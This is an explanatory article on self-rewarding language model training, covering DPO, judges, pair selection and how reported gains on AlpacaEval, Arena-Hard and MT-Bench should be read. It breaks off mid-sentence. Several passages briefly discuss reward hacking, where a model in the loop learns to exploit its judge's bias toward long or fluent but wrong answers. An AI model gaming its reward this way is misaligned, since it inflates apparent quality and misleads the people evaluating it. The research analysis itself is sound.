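# Iterative self-rewarding preference training and the size of its reported gains

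## What self-rewarding training is and what its gains are measured in

Self-rewarding training is a way to improve a language model using the scores it gives its own responses. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores each one as a judge, and is then trained to prefer the responses it scored highest over those it scored lowest. The retrained model then repeats these steps. Each pass through the steps is a round, and the repeated rounds make up a self-rewarding loop. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) and reported that their model followed instructions better after each round.

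Results since then have been mixed. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* that the same recipe improves models in some settings and sharply degrades them in others, for reasons researchers still understand poorly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists spurious rewards, bias and badly calibrated judging as weaknesses of self-reward methods in general.

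### The parts of the loop

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. It can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer requests. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce those responses. The training data includes no worse responses for comparison.

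Preference training adds that comparison by using preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives a response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to write responses that score highly.

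Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference. It also works offline, from a stored set of pairs. The training loop runs in rounds because developers who want the model to learn from its current responses have to stop, collect and label new ones, and run DPO again.

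The labels can come from a language model too. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested this practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A model can either pick the better of two responses or grade a single response on a scale. GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. But when the researchers showed GPT-4 two deliberately similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict was consistent in only 65% of cases. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred an answer padded with a needlessly repeated list in 91.3% of trials, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. GPT-4 also sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem that it could solve when asked separately.

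Studies of self-rewarding training use two judges. The training judge is the model being trained, which scores its own responses during training. The evaluation judge is a separate model, usually a version of GPT-4, that decides the benchmark comparisons afterwards. Errors by the training judge can spoil the training, and errors by the evaluation judge can hide this by making the results look like progress.

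### Where the method came from

Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, and researchers had replaced them with labels from a language model before 2024. Yuan and colleagues trace this approach to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model gives feedback on responses and developers train a reward model on that feedback. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Lee and colleagues, who found that AI and human feedback performed roughly equally. In these methods, the reward came from a separate model that did not change as the model being trained improved.

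The idea of repeating preference training came from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, December 2023), a Meta paper that shares several authors with the self-rewarding paper. Xu and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it with DPO on human preference pairs. The resulting model wrote four responses to each of a further set of prompts. A fixed external reward model scored them, the best and worst responses to each prompt became a new pair, and the researchers trained again on the old and new pairs together. They called this iterative DPO. On 805 test prompts, the win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rose from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three runs.

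A second pass of DPO on fresh responses brought a gain with an ordinary reward model and no self-scoring. Some of the improvement from a self-rewarding loop may therefore come from repeating DPO on new data, and only a comparison with other training can separate that part from whatever the self-scoring contributes.

A month later Yuan and colleagues replaced the external reward model with the model in training itself, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They worried that because human preference data is limited in size and quality, a reward model trained on it may judge no better than the people who supplied it. Their second concern was that a frozen reward model cannot improve as the language model does. In the abstract of the ICML conference version, they put this second point a little differently, writing that reward models need more human preference data to improve further.

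A prompt can ask a model to score a response, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at judging. Better judging would produce better preference pairs, which would train a better model in the next round. Yuan and colleagues hoped for this "virtuous circle" but expected it to level off in practice.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a model that gets better at responding also gets better at judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, argues that the pairs in the loop train the model only to respond. If its judging doesn't improve, training soon levels off, or the model learns to exploit the judge's habits. The follow-up therefore also has the model compare its own judgements and trains it on those comparisons. Yuan and colleagues could answer that their model's agreement with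 human rankings rose from round to round without new training examples of judging. Whether such a rise is large enough to keep the loop going has to be tested.

The term "self-rewarding" now also covers methods without a judge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the reward for a response as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. The model doesn't write an assessment or apply scoring criteria, so guarantees proved for this reward do not automatically hold for a training loop in which the model grades its own responses.

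### The three benchmarks

Most reported gains are measured on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. All three give the tested model open-ended requests and use a GPT-4 model to judge its responses.

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 single-turn prompts. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, the tested model $m$ and a fixed opponent $b$, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to every prompt $x$. A GPT-4 Turbo evaluation judge then reads the two responses, $z_m$ and $z_b$, and returns a probability $f$ that the tested model's response is the better one. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities:

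$$\text{win rate}(m, b) = \frac{100}{805} \sum_{x} f(z_m, z_b, x)$$

A model compared with itself scores 50%. A score of 20% means only that the judge usually chose GPT-4 Turbo's response, not that the model failed on four prompts out of five. Many papers also report a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would be if both responses were equally long.

The prompts are mainly simple instructions, according to AlpacaEval's own website. Some come from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations from which Yuan and colleagues also took their supervised training examples. The benchmark is therefore close to the kind of request their model was trained on, though this does not imply that test prompts leaked into training.

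Arena-Hard is the more demanding test. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, began with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts on seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge. The researchers discarded the low-scoring prompts and drew 500 from the rest, two from each of 250 topics. A model's answers are compared with those of GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4. The evaluation judge, by default GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own answer before comparing the two on a five-step scale, so a heavy defeat counts for more than a narrow one. It judges every pair in both orders, making 1,000 judgements per model, and a statistical model turns these into a win rate.

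MT-Bench usually has GPT-4 grade a model's responses out of 10 without comparing them to another model's. Zheng and colleagues wrote its 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths, coding and roleplay. Each question has two turns. For example, the first might ask for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. MT-Bench is the only one of the three benchmarks that tests a follow-up request, and Yuan and colleagues used only single-turn prompts in their training loop.

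The benchmarks also differ in how finely they distinguish between models, which matters when the models are successive rounds of the same training loop. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models from early 2024 and counted the pairs whose confidence intervals did not overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the pairs, AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control 83.2%, and MT-Bench 22.6%. Li and colleagues also made Arena-Hard, but the gap between MT-Bench and the other two is too large for that to explain. A rise of a few tenths of a point on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence on its own.

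### Why equal win rates may not be equal results

A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge. Both versions of AlpacaEval use the same prompts, but the first used Davinci-003 as the opponent and GPT-4 as the judge, while the second uses GPT-4 Turbo as both. In the first version, the small model Alpaca 7B had a win rate of 26.5% and GPT-4 had 95.3%, according to AlpacaEval's documentation. In the second, Dubois and colleagues list them at 2.6% and 23.6%. The gap between the two models shrank from about 69 points to 21, so neither win rates nor gains in points can be compared across versions.

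The opponent and the judge both changed in that example, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues varied only the judge. They ranked models on Arena-Hard with several judges and compared each ranking with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena. The rank correlation was 93.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 77.0% with Claude 3 Opus, so the choice of judge can change the order of the same models.

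The useful measure of self-rewarding training is the rise over the start model, the model as it stands just before round 1, on one benchmark with one opponent and one judge. A final score alone also reflects how strong the start model was. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the final 70-billion-parameter model of Yuan and colleagues reached a raw win rate of 20.4%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the newer 8-billion-parameter model from which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* starts, has a raw win rate of 22.6% on that benchmark before any self-rewarding training. It also scores 20.6% on Arena-Hard, but the closeness to 20.4% is a coincidence, since the two benchmarks use different prompts and opponents.

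### How papers number their rounds

Papers count iterations differently, so identifying the start model takes some care. Yuan and colleagues call the pretrained model M0. They produce M1, their "Iteration 1", by supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses and on scored responses that teach the model to judge. DPO on self-scored pairs begins only with M2, so their "three iterations" contain two rounds of it. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, "Iteration 1" is already a DPO pass, and there are four such passes. Xu and colleagues count DPO on human preference pairs as the first iteration.

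| Paper | Model that writes the first responses for scoring | Model after training on them | Passes of this kind | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | 1 | External reward model |
| Yuan and colleagues | M1 (Iteration 1) | M2 (Iteration 2) | 2 | The model itself |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | "SFT on EFT" | M1 (Iteration 1) | 4 | The model itself |

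*Why Self-Rewarding Works* numbers its starting model 0, so its first pass produces model 1. Below, round 1 always means the first DPO pass on pairs that the model itself scored, so "Iteration 3" is round 2 for Yuan and colleagues and round 3 in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*.

The labels affect the size of a gain as well as its timing. The headline gain in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is measured from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as Meta released it. Before round 1, the researchers fine-tuned that model on judge-training data, which alone raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by about 2.5 points. The headline gain therefore includes an increase that came from supervised training rather than the loop.

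Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary. They had run the loop in a single setting, their model's responses had grown longer, and a language model had both supplied the reward in training and scored some of the benchmarks. These limitations leave open how large the gain over the start model is, whether other groups obtain it, and how much of it remains after each check on length, judges and tasks, and after comparison with simpler training methods.

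## Running one round: responses, scores, pairs and training

Before round 1, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on examples of answering requests and examples of scoring answers.

### Preparing the start model

The researchers used 3,200 examples from Open Assistant to teach the model to answer. They took only the first turn of English conversations, and only responses that human annotators had ranked best.

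The judge-training data took more work because Open Assistant has several human-ranked responses to the same prompt, but no written assessments or scores out of five. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 3,200 examples alone and had it write a justification and a score for each response. They kept an example only if the order of the scores matched the human ranking. Many responses received a 4, so they also discarded some of those to keep the scores varied. This left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing the judge. In notes on the paper for the data company Oxen.ai, Schoeninger gives slightly different counts, 1,775 and 531, and links to a community reconstruction of both datasets.

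The judge-training data raised the model's pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranked in the same order as human annotators, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The data did not make the model's answers worse. When GPT-4 compared the models trained with and without it, each won about 31% of the comparisons and the rest were ties. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the same data raised agreement with human rankings only from 62.8% to 63.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions.

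Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without judge-training data. That model did not always give its scores in the requested format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. Responses with equal scores cannot form a pair, so this run produced only 541 pairs in round 1 and 429 in round 2. The main run produced 3,964 and 6,942 pairs from the same number of new prompts.

The loop without judge-training data still improved on the fine-tuned model, but it did much worse than the main run, and the gap widened in round 2. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of pair quality and quantity, because the main run had seven times as many pairs in round 1 and sixteen times as many in round 2. A run with good judge training but only 541 pairs would show how much of the gap came from quantity alone.

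### Writing prompts and responses

Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's chat version of the model, generated the new prompts. The researchers gave it eight example prompts at a time, six from the human-written set and two model-generated, and it produced more in the same style. They then filtered out prompts that were too similar to existing ones, had an unsuitable length or contained certain keywords.

They used a separate prompt writer to save time by preparing the whole pool in advance. To check whether the models in the loop could do this job, they gave the start model and both later models 30 sets of examples. All three wrote new prompts every time, but the later two often went on to answer them, and that extra text would need to be cut. The separate prompt writer therefore seems to be a convenience, though they did not train on the self-written prompts in this check.

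For each prompt, the model wrote four responses by sampling, which means it chose each next word partly at random. This makes the responses differ, so the judge has something to choose between. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and it was 0.7 here. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used a temperature of 0.8 and sampled seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts per round, then removed exact duplicates, usually no more than 50 of the 35,000 responses.

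### Scoring with the rubric

The model then judged each response separately. Its instructions contained the user's request, the response and a rubric under which a response collects up to five points:

1. It is relevant and provides some information, even if incomplete.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is direct, comprehensive and well organised.
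5. It is impeccably tailored to the question, reflects expert knowledge and contains nothing extraneous.

The model first wrote a justification of up to 100 words and then gave the total.

Yuan and colleagues chose this rubric after comparing it with a multiple-choice prompt from earlier research, in which the model picks one of five described levels of quality. They tested both on the model that had no judge training. Pairwise accuracy was 65.1% with the additive rubric and 26.6% with the multiple-choice prompt. The second figure is below the 50% expected from random ordering, although tied scores may partly explain this. The rank correlation between the multiple-choice scores and the human rankings was also negative, at −0.18.

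Yuan and colleagues think the additive rubric works better because the model can break the task into smaller questions. This is plausible, but the two prompts also describe good responses in different words, so the result supports this rubric more than it supports additive scoring in general. It still shows that an apparently minor choice of wording can determine whether the training judge is usable.

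None of the five criteria requires the response to be correct. The closest is the fifth, which mentions "expert knowledge", but a confident wrong answer can seem expert. The fourth criterion rewards comprehensive answers, and only the fifth penalizes unnecessary material. A model that applies the rubric faithfully could therefore still reward fluent errors and long responses.

A model's score for the same response can change from one sample to the next, so Yuan and colleagues sampled three judgements per response and averaged them. Averaging also reduces ties, because a single score from 0 to 5 has six possible values and an average of three has sixteen. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used eleven judgements per response, because larger numbers gave similar or worse correlation with human judgements in early experiments. With seven responses per prompt, this comes to 77 judgements, compared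 with 12 in the original recipe. The paper still reports frequent ties on its five-point scale.

### From four scores to one pair

The following invented example shows how one prompt becomes a preference pair.

| Response | Three sampled scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | Chosen |
| B | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 | None |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |
| D | 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | Rejected |

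Response A has the highest average and D the lowest, so they form the pair, and B and C are discarded. If only the first score in each row had been used, A and C would have tied for first. If all four responses had averaged 4.00, the prompt would have produced no pair.

The rule is also common in training with an external reward model. *BEACON* (2025), for example, describes a DPO set-up that pairs the highest-scored of 16 responses with the lowest and drops a prompt if all 16 scores are the same.

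### Why the extremes can work with a weak judge

Two random responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a small scoring error can reverse their order. The highest- and lowest-scored of several responses usually differ more in quality, so it takes a larger error to reverse them.

Suppose that response quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the judge orders two random responses correctly 60% of the time. It would then order the highest- and lowest-scored responses correctly about 68% of the time in a group of four, and about 73% of the time in a group of seven.

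Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *West-of-N*. If the judge's estimate of the probability that one response is better than another is always within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, then as the number of responses grows without limit, the extreme pair is in the right order with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$.

The error bound $\epsilon$ enters the proof twice. With enough responses, the judge picks the pair with the highest estimated probability. That estimate is at least $1 - \epsilon$, because the judge's estimate for a pair whose true order is certain would be at least that high. The picked pair's true probability can be lower than its estimate by at most another $\epsilon$, so it is at least $1 - 2\epsilon$. The order is therefore right at least 80% of the time when $\epsilon = 0.1$, but the guarantee falls to 50%, no better than chance, when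 $\epsilon = 0.25$.

The theorem does not cover four or seven responses, and its condition has to hold for every possible pair. A judge with a systematic bias can fail this condition badly, and its errors do not cancel out as random ones do. If it overrates long responses, for example, the highest-scoring of many candidates will also tend to be the one it overrates most.

Pace and colleagues also tested the idea by training reward models to compare summaries. A reward model trained on human preferences was 70.9% accurate. When they added pairs that an existing model had labelled from only two responses each, accuracy fell to 70.2%. When they instead added pairs made of the responses that model ranked highest and lowest out of 64, accuracy rose to 72.5%. Across their datasets, the gain was smaller when the labelling model was less accurate. The labelling models were trained specifically to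 compare responses, so the experiment supports the pairing rule but not the use of a model's own rubric scores.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* has more direct evidence, because the researchers also ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop for comparison. They measured in two ways how often that loop's judge agreed with GPT-4. In the first, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. The judge then scored the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times. In the second, the judge scored seven responses, and GPT-4 then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A tie counted as half an agreement.

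| Model acting as judge | Agreement on pairs GPT-4 had labelled | Agreement on extremes the model picked | Agreement on extremes, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 51.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% |
| After round 1 | 56.5% | 55.2% | 59.6% |
| After round 2 | 52.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| After round 3 | 55.7% | 61.1% | 72.7% |
| After round 4 | 53.0% | 64.4% | 78.4% |

The judge was barely better than chance on the pairs GPT-4 had labelled. With 170 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 or 8 percentage points either way, so none of the figures in that column is clearly above 50%. When the pairs came from the responses each model had itself scored highest and lowest, agreement with GPT-4 was about ten points higher for the start model and about eleven points higher for the model after round 4. These differences fit the argument for extreme pairs, but picking extremes brought little or no advantage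 for the models after rounds 1 and 2.

The figures with and without ties are consistent only if about half of the extreme pairs were ties. These pairs probably tied because GPT-4's verdict changed when the two responses swapped places. If so, for about half of the prompts, GPT-4 did not consistently prefer either response, even though the judge had scored the two furthest apart.

The table does not measure how accurate the labels are in the actual loop, because all the test responses came from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas in each round the judge scores responses from the newly trained model. GPT-4 is also only a stand-in for human judgement. If both GPT-4 and the training judge prefer longer responses, they can agree because of length rather than quality, and this agreement would look stronger if the extremes differed more in length.

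Sampling many more responses does not keep improving the result. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used an external reward model to score responses and increased the number per prompt from 5 to 200. When they paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, results on AlpacaEval 2.0 fluctuated or declined as the number grew. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about three percentage points better when they instead paired a response scoring two standard deviations above the prompt's average with one scoring two below. They suspect that the model overfits to the most extreme pairs.

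Pairs with very similar scores were worse still. When the chosen response was two standard deviations above the average and the rejected one was one standard deviation above it, the length-controlled win rate was 34.6%, compared with 48.2% for the best pairing. Yuan and colleagues drop only exact ties, so a pair with averages of 4.33 and 4.00 would be kept. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores might help, although it would leave fewer pairs.

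Sampling more responses would still have some drawbacks even if the judge made no mistakes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed reward models trained on pairs from a perfect judge. More responses per prompt widened the quality gap within each pair, but the pairs covered a narrower range of comparisons and rarely included responses of middling quality. Pukdee and colleagues recommend more responses per pair when labels are scarce and fewer when generating responses is the main constraint. In a self-rewarding loop, each additional response adds both generation and labelling work, because the model has to write it and then score it several times.

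### Training on the pairs with DPO

DPO uses only the order of the two responses. A pair with averages of 4.33 and 3.00 has the same standing as one with 4.33 and 4.00, because the scores themselves do not enter the formula. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, give the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For one pair it is

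$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big), \qquad d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes $y$ in response to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the frozen reference model. The log-probability ratio $d(y)$ is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second, so it is positive if the response is more probable than under the reference model and negative if it is less probable. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly changes in the response probabilities affect the loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

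When training begins from the reference model, the two models are identical. Both log-probability ratios are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose that after some training the log-probability ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen response is now about seven times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the calculation is:

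- margin: $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$
- preference probability: $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$
- loss: $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, even though the chosen response would have become less probable. The loss can therefore fall without the model becoming more likely to write the chosen responses.

The size of each training update depends on two factors. The first is the probability the model still gives to the wrong preference, which is $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$ in the example, so pairs that the model already separates well have less influence. The second is how differently the model's parameters affect the probabilities of the two responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prove an upper limit on the second factor that shrinks as the model's internal representations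 of the two responses become more alike. The model therefore learns little from a pair whose chosen and rejected responses are nearly the same.

Wang and colleagues ran a self-rewarding loop with Llama-3.1-8B and used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected responses. As training progressed, the gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its initial size, and their representations became more similar. They conclude that the loop gradually removes its own training signal. The measurements are consistent with this but do not rule out other reasons for a loop to stop improving, such as wrong labels.

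Yuan and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the top-scored responses alone, without preference pairs, but found no version of it that helped. The main settings of their loop, next to those of the self-rewarding loop in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, were:

| Setting | Yuan and colleagues | *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 70B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
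| Responses per prompt | 4 | 7 |
| Judgements per response | 3 | 11 |
| $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pairs per training step | 16 | 32 |
| Initial DPO learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| Saved version kept | Selected with Claude 2 | After 5, 1, 2 and 2 of 10 passes over the data, in rounds 1 to 4 |

### Where outside help enters

The model in a self-rewarding loop supplies its own scores, but the original recipe relied on people and other models at several points:

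- **Human data.** People wrote the 3,200 example responses. Their rankings also determined which judge-training examples stayed in and showed which scoring prompt worked better.
- **The prompt writer.** Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new prompts. Meta had trained it on proprietary preference data, which Yuan and colleagues put at more than a million annotations. It wrote none of the responses that the model in the loop scored.
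- **The choice of when to stop.** Yuan and colleagues saved the model every 200 training steps. Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compared each saved version with the previous one on 253 validation prompts, and the researchers used its verdicts to stop training early. A judge from outside the loop therefore helped to select the models whose results they reported.

Later versions of the loop also use outside help. Wang and colleagues built their judge-training data from UltraFeedback, a public set of scored responses, and kept only examples on which GPT-4o's ranking matched the existing one. They say humans gave the existing ratings, but Pace and colleagues say GPT-4 did.

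### How a failing round shows

Most problems are visible in the scores and pairs before DPO training begins, when it is still cheap to stop.

| Sign | What to record in each round | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Parse errors | Share of judgements without a valid score | The model without judge-training data often ignored the format |
| Tied scores | Distribution of averages, and share of prompts with no gap | Scores converged on 4 |
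| Few pairs | Pairs kept per prompt | 541 pairs, then 429 |
| Growing length | Average length of chosen and rejected responses | Responses more than doubled in length over two rounds |

Parse errors are easy to miss because the average can leave out invalid judgements. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the researchers also trained the model to judge, and it began to give scores such as 4.75, although the rubric calls for whole points. A script that expects whole numbers could discard such a score or read it as 4. The average score also rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds, which left little room below the maximum to tell good responses from better ones.

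If the chosen responses are consistently longer than the rejected ones, DPO will teach the model to write longer responses. Selecting pairs with a rule that favours shorter responses can counteract this.

A judge that scores at random also produces few ties, so a large number of pairs does not show that the labels are right. Finding wrong labels requires comparing them with something other than the judge's own scores. Yuan and colleagues used their 541 held-out examples with human rankings to do this.

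The log-probability ratios in the DPO formula imply a preference between any two responses. Zhou and colleagues compared this preference with the same model's verdict as a judge, a check that needs no new human data. In a self-rewarding loop with Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs from the latest training round and on 50% to 52% of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance. DPO pushes the ratios towards the labels from the previous round, so the disagreement on pairs the model had just trained on suggests that its new verdicts often contradicted those labels. Zhou and colleagues point out that the new verdicts could be better, but in that case the model had just trained on many wrong labels.

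## What the original papers reported

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues reported that two rounds of self-rewarding training doubled their model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Later that year, a team with some of the same members ran four rounds on a newer, much smaller model, and its win rate rose by about the same number of percentage points.

### Two rounds with Llama 2 70B

The fine-tuned baseline in the table is Llama 2 70B trained without the judge-training data.

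| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | Not reported | 6.85 |
| Start model | 9.94% | 6.78 |
| After round 1 | 15.38% | 7.01 |
| After round 2 | 20.44% | 7.25 |

On the AlpacaEval leaderboard at the time, Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 13.87% and GPT-4 0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, scored 15.76%. Llama 2-Chat is the more useful comparison because Meta built it from the same pretrained Llama 2 with far more human preference data. GPT-4 0613 scored six points below the older GPT-4 0314 (22.07%), so rank on this leaderboard is at best a loose guide to overall ability.

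Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their models directly on 256 other prompts. GPT-4 judged every pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start model against baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| After round 1 against start model | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% |
| After round 2 against after round 1 | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |
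| After round 1 against baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| After round 2 against baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% |

Each round produced a model that beat its predecessor roughly four times as often as it lost. The researchers also compared the models blind on a small set of prompts, and more often preferred the newer model.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" described its results as preliminary. It noted that the experiments covered a single setting, that the model's responses had become longer, and that safety had not been evaluated. It also left open whether a model in such a loop could learn to exploit its own judging.

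### Four rounds with Llama 3 8B

The second set of results comes from the ordinary self-rewarding loop that the researchers ran for comparison in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. They added measures to keep responses from growing longer, so this loop does not exactly match the original method.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | MT-Bench |
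|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct as released | 22.92% | 22.57% | 20.6% (18.6 to 22.4) | 8.12 |
| Start model | 25.47% | 25.10% | 24.2% (22.2 to 26.0) | 7.94 |
| After round 1 | 26.93% | 27.12% | 23.2% (21.5 to 25.1) | 7.91 |
| After round 2 | 30.38% | 29.77% | 26.3% (24.2 to 28.6) | 7.89 |
| After round 3 | 34.87% | 34.59% | 28.2% (26.2 to 30.1) | 7.98 |
| After round 4 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 27.3% (25.3 to 29.5) | 8.03 |

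The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 12.6 points over the released model, and the Arena-Hard score rose by 6.7. More than half of the Arena-Hard rise came before round 1. The paper's larger headline figures, 39.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 29.1% on Arena-Hard, are from its own method, which also trains the model on comparisons of the model's judgements.

The AlpacaEval gain fell to 0.6 points in round 4. Yuan and colleagues had seen no such slowdown, with gains of 5.4 and 5.1 points, but they ran only two rounds.

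Unlike on the other two benchmarks, the final model scored slightly below the released one on MT-Bench. Its answers to follow-up requests got worse (from 7.91 to 7.68), which outweighed a small improvement in its first answers (from 8.32 to 8.38). The training prompts had only one turn, which could explain the difference, but Yuan and colleagues also used one-turn prompts and their MT-Bench score went up.

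The papers also differ on whether the training judge improved. Yuan and colleagues found that its pairwise accuracy against human rankings rose from 78.7% before round 1 to 80.4% and then 81.7%. In the Llama 3 loop, agreement with human rankings started at 63.2%, reached 64.1% after round 2 and ended at 61.5%. Both test sets contained only about 190 prompts, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance. The Llama 3 model improved on AlpacaEval even though its agreement with human rankings did not clearly improve, so a gain of this size may not require the "virtuous circle".

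### One gain on several scales

The AlpacaEval result of Yuan and colleagues can sound modest or dramatic depending on the scale.

| Scale | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20.44 − 9.94 | 10.5 points |
| Ratio of win rates | 20.44 / 9.94 | 2.06 times |
| Ratio of odds | (20.44 / 79.56) / (9.94 / 90.06) | 2.33 times |
| Head to head, ties counted as half | 62.5 + 27.7 / 2 | 76% |

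The first three rows use the same two win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The last row comes from the 256-prompt test against the fine-tuned baseline, which performed about as well as the starting model.

**Percentage points** are suited to measuring how many more comparisons the model would win against this particular opponent, which here is about 85 of the 805 prompts. Sampling error is also easiest to calculate in points.

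The ratio of win rates is the least useful of the four because it depends heavily on how low the start model scored. A rise from 1% to 2% is also a doubling. The same result is also a fall in losses from 90.1% to 79.6%, or about 12%.

Odds are wins divided by losses, and the ratio of the odds after training to the odds before is better for comparing gains from different starting points. In the Llama 3 loop, the raw win rate rose by 10.3 points over the start model, almost the same as the 10.5 points with Llama 2. But the odds in the Llama 3 loop rose by a factor of only 1.6, because the start model already won a quarter of its comparisons. Measured by odds, the original Llama 2 gain is clearly larger.

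The odds also give a rough prediction of how two models would do against each other. Suppose each model has a fixed strength, and the odds of one beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A model whose odds against GPT-4 Turbo are 2.33 times those of its predecessor should then beat that predecessor 70% of the time, since 2.33 / 3.33 = 0.70. The measured 76% is fairly close, given that the prompts and the treatment of ties differed.

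A head-to-head rate measures how often the new model's answer is better than the old one's, which is what most users would want to know. It needs a stated rule for ties, because the 76% becomes 86% if ties are left out instead of counted as half a win.

Combining head-to-head win rates from successive rounds also doesn't reliably give the total gain. With ties counted as half, the model after round 1 beat the start model 72% of the time, and the model after round 2 beat the model after round 1 68% of the time. Multiplying the two odds predicts that the final model would beat the start model about 84% of the time, but its win rate against a baseline roughly equal to the start model was 76%. A paper that reports only each round's results against the previous one can therefore make the total gain look larger than it is.

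### How much could be sampling error

The 805 AlpacaEval prompts are a sample of the requests people might make, and another 805 would give a somewhat different win rate. AlpacaEval calculates the standard error from how much the judge's preferences vary across prompts. If every verdict were a plain win or loss, the standard error for a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts would be

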